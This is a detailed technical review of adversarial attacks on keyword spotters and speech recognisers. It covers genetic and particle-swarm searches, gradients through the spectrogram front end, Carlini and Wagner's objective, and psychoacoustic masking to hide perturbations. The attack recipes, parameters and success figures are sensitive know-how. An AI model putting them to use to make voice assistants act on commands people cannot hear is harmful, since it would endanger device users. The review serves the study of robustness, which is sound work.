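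They also compared the attacks with random noise, which Koerich and colleagues had not done. At an SNR of 20 dB, white noise changed the label in 21 per cent of attempts across the five networks, and the fast gradient sign method did so in 31 per cent. Ordinary noise might therefore have produced much of that method's effect at this level. The smallest-change attacks were far more effective with much quieter perturbations, but when Subramanian and colleagues tried perturbations made for one network on another, no pairing exceeded 10 per cent success.

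### What a spectrogram-only attack proves about a device

A device computes the spectrogram from the sound at its microphone. To give the network an altered spectrogram, an attacker would have to control the software between the front end and the network, and with that much control could simply change the network's output from "yes" to "no". An attack that stops at the spectrogram therefore demonstrates a weakness in the network, but not a way to make a smart speaker respond incorrectly.

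If no grid within a given budget changes the network's answer, then no recording whose spectrogram stays within that budget can change it either, because an attacker who edits cells freely could choose any spectrogram that a real recording produces. This inference requires a proof that no harmful grid exists. A failed attack does not prove this, as the convolutional music network shows. If the network is vulnerable to edited grids, it may still be safe against recordings, because the harmful grids might all be ones that no sound produces.

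The experiment with four keywords closes part of this gap, since the attack produced recordings that the network misclassified. But it was run entirely on a computer. Playing such a recording to a device would add the effects of a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, and the device's moving window might not line up with the clip. The attackers also had the network's parameters, and the low success of transferred perturbations in the sound-event tests suggests that this can matter a lot.

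If an edited spectrogram loses its effect after Griffin-Lim, that is equally weak evidence that the device is safe. Griffin-Lim uses only the magnitudes to search for a recording, not the network's output, so it may miss a nearby recording that the network would misclassify. Pintor and colleagues give an example from image classification, where a defended system compressed each picture before classifying it. Two automated attacks that ignored the compression left 51 and 70 per cent of the pictures correctly classified. When the researchers included an approximation of the compression in the attack's gradients, about 1 per cent were still classified correctly. The equivalent attack on a keyword spotter includes the front end and changes the recording's samples directly.

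## 2018–2019: changing the recording itself

An attacker who changes the samples of a recording does not need Griffin-Lim at the end, because the result is already a sound. The hard part is finding which of the 16,000 samples to change, and in which direction. The software that trains a keyword spotter computes gradients only as far back as the network's input, the log-mel spectrogram or the MFCCs, but the attacker needs them one stage further back, at the samples.

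In January 2018, two groups reached opposite conclusions about computing gradients through the front end, which converts a recording into spectrogram or MFCC features. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) said in *Did you hear that?* that the spectrogram and MFCC steps are not differentiable and that no efficient way exists to compute a gradient through them, so they built an attack that uses no gradients. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, computed the gradient through a similar front end and used it to attack a speech recogniser.

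### A genetic search without gradients

Alzantot and colleagues attacked the small convolutional keyword spotter that comes with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Their attacker doesn't know the network's parameters or design, but can submit any recording and read the probability it assigns to each word. The attacker searches for a suitable perturbation with a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates over many rounds by keeping and mixing the better ones.

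Suppose the attacker wants a recording of "yes" to be classified as "no". The program first makes a population of copies of the recording and adds random noise to some of the samples in each, changing only the low 8 of a sample's 16 bits. In a sample of 1,234, for example, the low 8 bits hold 210 and the rest hold 1,024, so the program can change the sample to any value from 1,024 to 1,279. No sample can change by more than 255, under 0.8 per cent of the largest possible value. The limit is the same for every recording, so a softly spoken "yes" gets relatively more noise than a shouted one.

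The program then runs every copy through the network and computes each copy's fitness from the probability of "no". In *adversarial audio*, the code that Alzantot published for the attack, a sample output of the keyword spotter gives "yes" a probability of 0.33, "left" 0.18 and "no" 0.09. If fitness were simply the probability of "no", a copy with that output would have a fitness of 0.09.

Selection decides which candidates become parents. A candidate with score $s_i$ has the probability

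$$q_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the search favours the best. With scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 and a temperature of 0.1, the three candidates have probabilities of 0.14, 0.23 and 0.63. At a temperature of 0.01 the best one becomes a parent practically every time, and the search loses its variety.

Crossover mixes two parents into a child. If one parent's noise helps during the vowel and the other's helps during the final hiss, a child can inherit both. Mutation then adds new random noise to the children with a very small probability, introducing changes that no parent had. The children replace the old population, and the program repeats the cycle until the network classifies a candidate as "no" or 500 rounds have passed.

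Alzantot and colleagues drew 500 clips at random from Speech Commands, 50 for each of the ten command words, and tried to get each clip classified as each of the other nine words. Of these 4,500 attempts, 87 per cent succeeded. Untargeted attacks succeeded every time. Generating one adversarial example took a median of 37 seconds on a desktop computer with an Nvidia Titan X graphics card.

Alzantot and colleagues also asked 23 people to label successful adversarial clips, without telling them the original or the target word. Of the 1,500 labels collected, 89 per cent were the original word, 0.6 per cent the attacker's word and 9.4 per cent something else. The 0.6 per cent, about nine labels, is good evidence that the attack did not simply make "yes" sound like "no". The 9.4 per cent is harder to interpret because they give no figure for unaltered clips, some of which are probably unclear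 anyway. Listeners were also asked only about the word, so someone who heard "yes" through obvious hiss would have counted as unaffected.

### The derivative through the front end

Alzantot and colleagues were right that training a keyword spotter on MFCCs never requires a gradient through the front end. The obstacle to computing one was probably the software, since every step of the front end has a simple derivative. Their code feeds a whole audio file into a ready-made TensorFlow graph that includes the front end, and an attacker who wants gradients may have to rebuild the front end from operations that TensorFlow can differentiate.

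*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) gives four of these derivatives for a speech recogniser whose front end has no mel filters. The mel sum adds a fifth derivative. In the table, $m$ is the position of a sample within its window, and $u$ and $v$ are the real and imaginary parts of $X[t,k]$.

| Step | Computation | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
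| Window | $x_w[t,m] = w[m]\,x[tH+m]$ | $w[m]$ |
| Fourier transform | $X[t,k] = \sum_m x_w[t,m]\,e^{-2\pi i k m/K}$ | $e^{-2\pi i k m/K}$ |
| Squared magnitude | $P[t,k] = u^2 + v^2$ | $2u$ and $2v$ |
| Mel sum | $E[t,b] = \sum_k M[b,k]\,P[t,k]$ | $M[b,k]$ |
| Logarithm | $S[t,b] = \ln(E[t,b]+c)$ | $1/(E[t,b]+c)$ |

Only the squared magnitude needs care, because it has no well-defined derivative with respect to a complex number. The solution is to differentiate with respect to the real and imaginary parts separately.

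The chain rule multiplies the derivatives along every path from a sample to the loss and adds up the paths:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x[n]} = \sum_{t,b} \frac{\partial L}{\partial S[t,b]}\cdot\frac{1}{E[t,b]+c}\cdot\sum_k M[b,k]\,\frac{\partial P[t,k]}{\partial x[n]}.$$

The first factor is the gradient at the spectrogram, which the attacks on edited spectrograms already used. The outer sum runs over the two or three frames that contain the sample. For a network with MFCC input there is one more linear step, in which the gradient at cell $S[t,b]$ is a sum over the coefficients:

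$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial S[t,b]} = \sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial C[t,j]}\cos\left(\frac{\pi j(b-\tfrac12)}{40}\right).$$

The window, the Fourier transform and the squared magnitude together give

$$\frac{\partial P[t,k]}{\partial x[n]} = 2\,w[m]\,\lvert X[t,k]\rvert\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k m}{K} + \phi[t,k]\right), \qquad m = n - tH,$$

where $\phi[t,k]$ is the phase of $X[t,k]$. The cosine has the frequency and phase of the wave that is already in the recording. If more energy in a cell would help the attack, the attacker strengthens that wave, and if less energy would help, the attacker weakens it. The attacker no longer has to guess the phase, but can compute it from the recording for every frame and frequency.

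The attacker adds the front end to the network as layers with fixed weights, and standard software then computes the whole gradient in one backward pass. The psychoacoustic-hiding attack did this for Kaldi, a speech-recognition toolkit, without affecting its accuracy. With no limit on how audible the changes could be, 500 gradient steps made Kaldi transcribe the attacker's chosen sentences with a word error rate of 1.43 per cent on 70 recordings.

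Attackers have since differentiated through much longer chains of computation. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) describes an attack that computes gradients through a diffusion model, which removes noise from speech by running a neural network many times, one after another. Storing all the intermediate results would take too much memory, so the attack recomputes them during the backward pass, which roughly doubles the computation.

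### Carlini and Wagner's objective

Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text system in an implementation by Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox. They wanted the quietest perturbation that produces a chosen transcription, and they measured its size by comparing its largest sample with the largest sample of the recording:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i\lvert\delta_i\rvert}{\max_i\lvert x_i\rvert}.$$

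If the largest sample in the recording is 10,000 and the largest change to any sample is 282, the perturbation's level is −31 dB relative to the recording. More negative values mean quieter perturbations.

Gradient descent cannot handle the condition "the output equals the target" directly, because the output stays the same under small changes and then switches all at once. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a loss $\ell$ that measures how far the output is from the target $t$. They also found that minimising the largest change directly tends to make the search oscillate, so they minimised the squared L2 norm and put a ceiling $B$ on the largest change:

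$$\text{minimise}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\ell(x+\delta,\,t) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le B.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much reaching the target counts relative to keeping the perturbation small. The attacker starts with a high ceiling. Each time the search finds a perturbation that works, the attacker lowers the ceiling and continues from that perturbation, until the search fails. For the recording with a largest sample of 10,000, lowering the ceiling from −20 to −26 dB halves the permitted change from 1,000 to about 500.

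The choice of $\ell$ affects how quiet the result is. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so the search keeps raising the probability of "no" after "no" has already won, and pays for it with a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner obtained quieter results with a margin loss. For a keyword spotter with logits $z$, it is

$$\ell = \max\left(\max_{j\neq t} z_j - z_t,\; 0\right).$$

(The formula in their paper reverses the two terms, which contradicts the explanation beside it.) With a logit of 6 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the loss is 6. Once "no" has the highest logit, the loss is zero, and all further steps go toward making the perturbation smaller.

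A transcription needs an additional step, because DeepSpeech outputs a probability for each character in each of 50 frames a second, and the same text can be spread over the frames in many ways. In three frames, "no" can appear as n-n-o, n-o-o, n-blank-o, blank-n-o or n-o-blank. Carlini and Wagner first used the CTC loss from DeepSpeech's own training, which adds up the probabilities of all such arrangements and takes the negative logarithm. They then held the arrangement this attack had produced fixed and refined the perturbation with the margin loss.

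They took the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, a Mozilla collection of read sentences, and chose ten wrong transcriptions at random for each. All 1,000 attacks with the CTC loss produced exactly the chosen text. The mean perturbation was −31 dB, and 95 per cent lay between −15 and −45 dB. The margin loss lowered the mean to −38 dB, but those perturbations worked reliably only with a simple decoder that takes the most likely character in each frame. One attack took up to 5,000 steps and about an hour on a single graphics card. Running ten at once reduced the time to a few minutes each.

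Making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing took a perturbation of less than −45 dB, while making it transcribe classical music as sentences took −20 dB and 20,000 steps. The experiment settled the disagreement of January 2018, since an attack that depends on the gradient through the front end succeeded in every attempt. However, the perturbations stopped working when Carlini and Wagner played them through a loudspeaker, and because DeepSpeech is now a historical system, the success rate is weak evidence about current speech recognisers.

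Carlini and Wagner also tried the fast gradient sign method on the audio samples, but it produced only untargeted errors. Close to the original recording, the sign step lowered the loss faster than a step towards a known adversarial example, but the improvement soon levelled off. They attributed this to the nonlinearity of the MFCCs and of DeepSpeech's many recurrent steps.

### What the logarithm does to quiet cells

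The logarithm probably accounts for part of that nonlinearity. Its derivative is $1/(E+c)$, where $E$ is a cell's energy and $c$ is a constant. If $c$ is 0.000001, the derivative is about 1 when $E$ is 1 and 500,000 when $E$ is 0.000001. The same small increase in energy therefore changes the quiet cell's value about half a million times as much as the loud cell's.

If an attacker raises the energy of a quiet cell just before the word "yes" from 0.000001 to 0.0001, they add 0.000099 units of energy. If the constant is negligible, the network's input rises by 20 dB, or 4.6 in natural logarithms, which is 23 times the change of 0.2 per cell in the earlier six-cell example. To raise a cell in the loud vowel from 1 by the same 20 dB, the attacker would have to add 99 units, a million times as much.

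The constant limits this effect, as the following values for the same quiet cell show.

| Constant $c$ | Rise in the cell, natural logarithm | Rise in dB |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.61 | 20.0 |
| 0.000001 | 3.92 | 17.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.68 | 3.0 |

Wang, Getreuer and colleagues (2016) call the usual choice of this constant ad hoc in *Trainable Frontend For Robust and Far-Field Keyword Spotting*. They were working at Google on detecting "Ok Google" in noisy rooms, not on attacks. They objected that the logarithm uses much of its range on near-silence, probably the least informative part of the sound, and amplifies faint signals there. Both properties also help an attacker.

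An attacker changes samples, though, and the squared magnitude in front of the logarithm reduces the advantage. The amplitude of a wave is the square root of its energy, so the quiet cell has an amplitude of 0.001 and the loud one an amplitude of 1. For a cell that contains a single frequency with amplitude $A$, the derivative of its value with respect to the amplitude is

$$\frac{d}{dA}\ln(A^2+c) = \frac{2A}{A^2+c}.$$

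With $c = 0.000001$, the sensitivity per unit of amplitude is 1,000 for the quiet cell and 2 for the loud one, so the quiet cell is about 500 times as sensitive. Adding 0.001 to each amplitude raises the quiet cell's value by 0.92 and the loud cell's by only 0.002.

In quiet cells, the gradient is also reliable only over a short distance. If the attacker adds 0.01 to the quiet cell's amplitude, the gradient predicts a rise of 10, but the cell rises by only 4.1. A single large step can therefore be badly wrong, which favours iterative attacks. In a completely silent cell the derivative is zero, even though adding an amplitude of 0.001 would raise the cell by 0.69. Starting from a little random noise avoids the zero derivative.

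Some front ends instead use a clipped logarithm, $\ln(\max(c, E))$, which Wang and colleagues mention as the other common variant. All cells with energy below $c$ then have the same value and zero gradient, so a gradient attack gets no information about them until something else raises their energy above $c$.

Wang and colleagues proposed replacing the logarithm with per-channel energy normalisation (PCEN), which divides each band's energy by a running average of its recent level. *EdgeSpot* (2026), a recent keyword spotter for small devices, uses it too. The formula is

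$$\mathrm{PCEN}[t,b] = \left(\frac{E[t,b]}{(c+\bar E[t,b])^{\gamma}} + d\right)^{r} - d^{\,r}, \qquad \bar E[t,b] = (1-s)\,\bar E[t-1,b] + s\,E[t,b].$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how strongly PCEN evens out loudness, $d$ and $r$ compress the result, and $s$ sets how quickly the average follows the sound.

The attacker still has an advantage in quiet cells under PCEN. With the fixed settings of Wang and colleagues ($\gamma = 0.98$, $d = 2$, $r = 0.5$, $s = 0.025$ and $c = 0.000001$), a cell with a steady energy of 0.000001 has a PCEN value of 0.13. If its energy jumps to 0.0001, its value rises to 3.0, compared with only 0.32 for a cell with a steady energy of 1. If the attacker holds the quiet cell at the new level, the running average catches up and the value falls back to about 0.27. Short bursts would therefore help the attacker more than steady noise.

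These calculations cover only the front end. The chain rule multiplies their results by the network's gradient at the cell, so an attacker gains little from changing the moments before a word if the network has been trained to barely respond to them. Background noise in a kitchen also fills the quiet cells and makes them less sensitive. People may still hear a low-energy change in near-silence, where no louder sound covers it.

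### SirenAttack

*SirenAttack* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2019) returned to attacks that need only the network's probabilities. It used particle-swarm optimisation, a search method modelled on a flock of birds. Each of the 25 particles is a candidate perturbation, with one number per audio sample. Each particle moves towards the best perturbations that it and the rest of the swarm have found.

The program scores a particle with a formula much like the margin loss, but with probabilities in place of logits:

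$$g = \max\left(\max_{j\neq t} p_j - p_t,\; 0\right).$$

For the unaltered recording of "yes", the classifier assigns a probability of 0.96 to "yes" and 0.0024 to "no", so the score is about 0.96. The score reaches zero when no other word has a higher probability than "no".

In a poster on the attack, Du and colleagues give the rule by which a particle moves. Write $a_i$ for the position of particle $i$, $v_i$ for its velocity, $b_i$ for the best position that it has visited and $b^*$ for the best position of the whole swarm:

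$$v_i \leftarrow \omega v_i + c_1 r_1\,(b_i - a_i) + c_2 r_2\,(b^* - a_i), \qquad a_i \leftarrow a_i + v_i.$$

The factors $r_1$ and $r_2$ are new random numbers between 0 and 1, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both 1.4961. Suppose a particle adds 100 to a sample and has a velocity of 20. Its own best position adds 120, and the swarm's best adds 200. With $\omega = 0.5$, $r_1 = 0.5$ and $r_2 = 0.4$, the new velocity is about 10 + 15 + 60 = 85, so the particle now adds about 185. The inertia $\omega$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1 during a run, so the swarm first explores widely and later searches near the best positions it has found.

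Each run has 30 steps. If a run fails, the program starts another with new particles plus the best one so far, for up to 300 runs. One adversarial example can therefore take at most 25 × 30 × 300 = 225,000 queries.

Du and colleagues selected 2,000 clips from Speech Commands, 200 for each of ten words, and tried to get each clip classified as each of the other nine words. They attacked TensorFlow's small convolutional network and six larger networks that they had adapted from image recognition. They limited the noise to 800, presumably in the units of 16-bit samples.

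| Network | Clean accuracy | Targeted success | Mean SNR | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 96.10% | 95.25% | 22.36 dB | 101 s |
| VGG19 | 91.39% | 88.10% | 18.22 dB | 332 s |
| DenseNet | 94.93% | 86.90% | 15.34 dB | 458 s |
| ResNet18 | 92.06% | 87.35% | 15.87 dB | 340 s |
| ResNeXt | 94.28% | 90.05% | 17.03 dB | 318 s |
| WideResNet18 | 90.80% | 89.25% | 17.57 dB | 368 s |
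| DPN-92 | 95.20% | 83.60% | 14.04 dB | 463 s |

The small network had the highest clean accuracy but was the easiest to fool, so clean accuracy is evidently a poor predictor of how well a network resists this attack.

The difficulty also depended strongly on the pair of words. On the small network, turning "yes" into "stop" took about 10 iterations, and turning "stop" into "yes" took about 160. In the poster's table of average times, every word took at most 0.3 minutes to become "stop", whereas "yes" took 4.8 minutes to become "on". An average over all pairs hides these differences, and an attacker who can choose among several harmful commands would choose the easiest.

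Du and colleagues had 200 native English speakers each listen to 20 unaltered and 20 adversarial clips. The listeners identified 93.5 per cent of the unaltered clips correctly and gave the original word for 92.0 per cent of the adversarial ones. Nobody heard the attacker's word. This comparison with unaltered clips, which the genetic attack's listener test lacked, suggests that the perturbation itself reduces listeners' accuracy very little. However, 38.5 per cent of participants called the adversarial clips a little noisy and 10.5 per cent called them noisy.

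Du and colleagues also sent 500 adversarial clips made for VGG19 to six speech recognisers that return only text. They report success rates of 39.6 per cent on Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, and between 10.0 and 21.2 per cent on services from Google, Microsoft, IBM, Houndify and Wit.ai. They don't report how often these services misheard the unaltered clips. Some of their example errors, such as "right" becoming "play" when the target was "on", look like the ordinary mistakes of a recogniser that expects whole sentences.

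### Access, queries and time

The table sets the two query-based searches beside the gradient attack.

| | Genetic search | Particle swarm | Gradient through the front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Alzantot and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner |
| Output to change | one of ten words | one of ten words | a whole transcription |
| Access | probabilities | probabilities | all parameters |
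| Maximum effort | 500 rounds for the whole population | 225,000 queries | 5,000 gradient steps |
| Time for one example | median 37 s | mean 101 to 463 s | about an hour, or a few minutes in batches |
| Targeted success | 87% | 83.6 to 95.25% | 100% |

The times do not show that genetic search is the fastest method, because Carlini and Wagner had to produce an exact sentence and kept searching for a quieter perturbation after the first success, while the genetic search stopped as soon as the label changed. The tests by Subramanian and colleagues provide a better comparison for sound classifiers with log-mel input. In those tests, iterative gradient attacks only had to produce some wrong label, and they almost always succeeded with much quieter perturbations than the swarm's.

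The figures also do not prove that the swarm is better than the genetic search. Both attacks targeted TensorFlow's small network, but its reported clean accuracy was 90 per cent in one experiment and 96.10 per cent in the other. Du and colleagues also allowed noise of up to 800, while Alzantot and colleagues allowed 255. When Du and colleagues reduced the number of runs to 100, the swarm's success rate fell to 82 per cent with a noise limit of 100 and was 90 per cent with a limit of 1,000. The higher noise limit may therefore explain much of the difference between the two attacks.

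The gradient's advantage is easier to establish. One backward pass computes how the loss depends on each of the 16,000 samples. An attacker who sees only probabilities could estimate the same gradient by changing one sample at a time, but each estimate would take 16,000 queries. The swarm's full allowance of 225,000 queries would be enough for about 14 such estimates. The swarm and the genetic search avoid this by testing changes to many samples at once, but each test provides much less information.

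Du and colleagues combined the two approaches in an attack on DeepSpeech. The swarm found a rough perturbation, and gradient steps refined it. On Common Voice, this reached 100 per cent success after 79 iterations, against 94 for gradient steps alone, so the swarm adds little once the attacker has the model's parameters.

Without access to the model's internals, the attacker needs a system that answers quickly and reveals its probabilities. Du and colleagues did not run their particle-swarm search directly against the commercial recognisers, because those return only text, from which an attacker cannot tell whether an attempt is getting closer to the target. A smart speaker poses the same problem and is also slow. Playing 225,000 one-second clips to it would take 62.5 hours, even without pauses.

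## 2018–2022: how loud the change is and whether listeners notice it

Alzantot and colleagues limited the change in each sample to 255 units, Carlini and Wagner reported perturbations whose peak was 31 dB below that of the recording, and Du and colleagues reported a signal-to-noise ratio of about 22 dB. These figures measure different things, so we cannot use them to determine which attack was the quietest. We also cannot tell from them whether a person would hear the change, because that depends on when the perturbation sounds, at which frequencies, and what else is audible at that moment.

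### Peaks, power and short segments

An L-infinity limit caps the largest change to any sample, and an attacker can enforce it by clipping each change. But a change of 0.01 counts the same under this limit whether the speaker shouts or whispers. Carlini and Wagner used a measure that corrects for this, the relative peak level, which compares the largest change with the largest sample of the recording.

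Neither measure depends on how long the perturbation lasts. Compare a click that changes one sample by 0.01 with a hiss that changes each of the 16,000 samples by either +0.01 or −0.01. Both have a peak of 0.01. Their power, the average of the squared samples, is very different, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) uses power:

$$P(\delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i^2, \qquad \mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P(x)}{P(\delta)}.$$

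Suppose that the recording has a largest sample of 0.5 and a power of 0.01.

| Measure | Click | Hiss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Relative peak level | −34 dB | −34 dB |
| Power of the perturbation | 0.00000000625 | 0.0001 |
| SNR | 62 dB | 20 dB |

The powers differ by a factor of 16,000, or about 42 dB, and neither peak measure reflects any of it.

The SNR depends on how long a perturbation lasts but not on when it occurs. Suppose that the word "yes" fills half of a clip with a power of 0.02, and that the other half is background noise with a power of 0.000001. A steady hiss of ±0.001 also has a power of 0.000001. Adding it gives an SNR of 40 dB over the whole clip, which makes the hiss look very quiet. The SNR is 43 dB during the word but 0 dB in the pauses, where the hiss is as strong as the background noise.

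The segmental SNR addresses this by computing an SNR for each of $M$ short segments, typically about 20 ms long, and averaging the results:

$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\mathrm{seg}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_{i\in m} x_i^2}{\sum_{i\in m}\delta_i^2}.$$

In the example, the segmental SNR is 21.5 dB, much closer to what a listener would expect from an audible hiss. A short burst can still have little effect on the average. If 49 segments have an SNR of 40 dB and one has −10 dB, the segmental SNR is 39 dB, although the burst is ten times as powerful as the speech in that segment.

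None of these measures accounts for frequency either. The threshold in quiet, the level of the quietest tone a person can hear in a silent room, depends strongly on frequency. A standard formula, which Qin and colleagues used in their attack on a speech recogniser, puts it at 23 dB for a tone of 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz. A perturbation at 10 dB would be inaudible at 100 Hz but clearly audible at 3,300 Hz, even though the SNR would be the same.

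### Quality scores

Perceptual quality scores estimate how people would rate a recording. The best known is PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), which the International Telecommunication Union standardised in 2001 for telephone speech. PESQ aligns the altered recording with the original, estimates how loud each sounds at each time and frequency, and converts the differences into a score, usually between 1 and 4.5. However, its designers fitted it to ratings of telephone distortions in whole sentences, not of adversarial perturbations in one-second words. Even when a recording is rated "good", listeners may hear a difference.

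Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, found this problem with other automated scores. They made perturbations under a loose, a medium and a strict limit on audibility. In the samples they listened to, the loose limit produced audible crackling and the strict one did not. But most of their five measures of quality and intelligibility did not differ statistically significantly between those two limits.

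Several newer scores come from neural networks, which can themselves be attacked. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) describes small perturbations that shift the ratings of such a network. When Schwarzer and colleagues optimised an attack against neural scores, the resulting perturbations fooled the scoring network instead of making the speech unintelligible. An attacker who optimises a perturbation against a quality score can therefore get a good score even when the recording is poor.

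### How a loud sound hides a quiet one

A loud sound can make a quieter one at a nearby frequency inaudible, an effect called masking. MP3 encoders rely on it to discard details that nobody would hear. They use a psychoacoustic model, a set of formulas fitted to hearing experiments, to compute a masking threshold for each time and frequency. An attacker can use the same thresholds to decide where to put a perturbation.

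To compute the masking thresholds, Qin and colleagues cut the recording into windows of 2,048 samples, each starting 512 samples after the one before. At 16,000 samples a second, each window lasts 128 ms, far longer than the windows a keyword spotter uses. For each window, they computed the level of every frequency in decibels and shifted the levels so that the loudest was 96 dB. This shift assumes a playback volume, which the audio file does not specify.

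The program then finds maskers, the frequencies that can hide others. A masker must be a local peak in the spectrum, lie above the threshold in quiet, and be the strongest frequency within half a Bark. The Bark scale measures frequency in steps that match the ear's resolution. Near 1,000 Hz, one Bark is about 160 Hz.

Each masker raises the threshold around it. If the masker has a level of $L$ decibels and a position of $b$ on the Bark scale, it hides sounds at a distance of $d$ Bark up to the level

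$$T(d) = L - 6.025 - 0.275\,b + s(d),$$

$$s(d) = \begin{cases} 27\,d & \text{if } d \le 0,\\ \left(-27 + 0.37\max(L-40,\,0)\right)d & \text{if } d > 0.\end{cases}$$

For a 70 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, $b$ is about 8.5, and the formula gives the following thresholds.

| Frequency of the quieter sound | Distance from the masker | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 850 Hz | −1 Bark | 34.6 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 0 | 61.6 dB |
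| 1,170 Hz | +1 Bark | 45.7 dB |
| 1,350 Hz | +2 Bark | 29.8 dB |

A loud tone hides higher frequencies better than lower ones, and the louder it is, the further up its masking reaches.

Finally, the program combines the thresholds of all maskers with the threshold in quiet, $A$, by adding their powers:

$$\theta[t,k] = 10\log_{10}\left(10^{A[k]/10} + \sum_j 10^{T_j[t,k]/10}\right).$$

Two maskers that can each hide a 40 dB sound can together hide a 43 dB sound. A one-second clip has 28 complete windows with 1,025 frequencies each, so the model produces 28,700 thresholds.

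In a recording of "yes", the masking thresholds are high around the strong frequencies of the vowel. Just before the word, only the recording's background noise can mask a perturbation. The logarithm also makes the spectrogram cells there the most sensitive to small changes.

Because the model uses long windows, an attacker can also misjudge which perturbations are audible. A 128 ms window may contain 60 ms of near-silence followed by the start of the vowel, but the model assigns one threshold per frequency to the whole window. Schwarzer and colleagues added masking over time to their own model, in which a loud sound can hide a quieter one for up to 100 ms after it but only 20 ms before it. A perturbation 50 ms before the vowel could lie below Qin's threshold and still be audible.

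### Keeping a perturbation below the threshold

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, added masking thresholds to the gradient attack on the speech recogniser Kaldi described earlier. At each time and frequency, they computed how far the perturbation was below the threshold and added a tolerance $\lambda$:

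$$\Phi^*[t,k] = \max\left(\theta[t,k] - D[t,k] + \lambda,\; 0\right),$$

where $D$ is the level of the perturbation. They rescaled these values to between 0 and 1 and multiplied the gradient by them, so that the attack mostly changed the places with room to spare. With a tolerance of 20 dB, a threshold of 50 dB and a perturbation of 35 dB leave a margin of 35 dB. Where the threshold is only 10 dB, the same perturbation leaves no margin, and the gradient becomes zero.

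Scaling the gradient according to hearing thresholds made the attack quieter but less reliable. Without scaling, the perturbation exceeded the thresholds by an average of 11.62 dB, and Kaldi got 1.43 per cent of the words in the attacker's sentence wrong. With scaling and a tolerance of 20 dB, the average excess fell to 7.04 dB, but the share of wrong words rose to 64.29 per cent. Choosing better moments in the recording for each sound of the hidden sentence reduced these figures to 5.49 dB and 36.43 per cent. The perturbations still exceeded the thresholds because scaling the gradient slows their growth but sets no firm limit.

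The experiment also suggests that SNR is a poor measure of audibility. Successful examples had a mean SNR of 21.76 dB with a tolerance of 20 dB, and 19.38 dB with no tolerance. The strictest setting was therefore noisier by SNR, even though its perturbations exceeded the hearing thresholds by less. Schönherr and colleagues explain that very strict settings need more steps, each of which can add some noise.

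Qin and colleagues took another approach in their attack on Lingvo, a speech recogniser from Google. They began with 1,000 gradient steps to find a perturbation with a small peak that produced the desired sentence. They then dropped the limit on the peak and minimised

$$\ell = \ell_{\mathrm{net}}(x+\delta,\,t) + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left(p_\delta[k] - \theta[k],\; 0\right)$$

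for another 4,000 steps. The term $\ell_{\mathrm{net}}$ measures how far the recogniser is from the target sentence $t$. The other term penalises any frequency at which the perturbation's level $p_\delta$ exceeds the threshold, and $K$ is the number of frequencies. Every 20 steps, the program raised $\alpha$ by a fifth if the attack was working, which put more weight on hiding the perturbation. Every 50 steps, it lowered $\alpha$ by a fifth if the attack was failing. All 1,000 attacks on recordings from audiobooks produced the target sentence exactly. The penalty is an average, though, so it discourages audible changes without ruling them out.

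Schwarzer and colleagues set a firm limit on loudness. After each gradient step, if any part of the perturbation exceeded the hearing model's threshold of audibility, they reduced it to that threshold. A component 6 dB above the threshold, for example, was reduced to half its amplitude. They also lowered all thresholds by 12 dB, because listeners in earlier studies had heard perturbations that were inaudible according to the model.

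Variants of these methods remain in use. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* tests tolerances from 0 to 40 dB, and *E2E-VGuard* (2025) uses a penalty like Qin's to hide perturbations in people's recordings that are meant to stop speech generators from copying their voices.

### Same word, audible difference, suspicious sound

A claim that listeners "did not notice" an attack can mean that they still heard the same word, that they could not hear a difference from the original, or that they did not find the sound suspicious. For example, a listener may understand "yes" perfectly through a crackle and would hear a difference from the original, but suspect nothing because they attribute the crackle to a cheap microphone.

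Whether listeners understand the word, hear a difference or find the clip suspicious must be tested separately. To test understanding, experimenters ask people to write down the word. The strictest common test for a difference is ABX, in which a person hears the original and the altered clip as A and B, then one of them again as X, and has to say which it was. Guessing is right 50 per cent of the time. To test suspicion, experimenters have to play one clip on its own, because a victim normally has no original to compare it with.

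Alzantot and colleagues asked listeners only about the word, but Du and colleagues also asked about noise. In the study by Du and colleagues, 38.5 per cent of participants found the adversarial clips a little noisy, but only 4.5 per cent thought the noise came from the clips themselves, so most who heard it apparently attributed it to something else.

Other studies asked the questions separately from the start. The survey in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) asked 25 people per clip whether they heard anything abnormal, then whether they heard any words, and then which of eight phrases they thought the clip contained. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) gave 25 people separate tasks for judging a single clip, comparing two clips and transcribing one.

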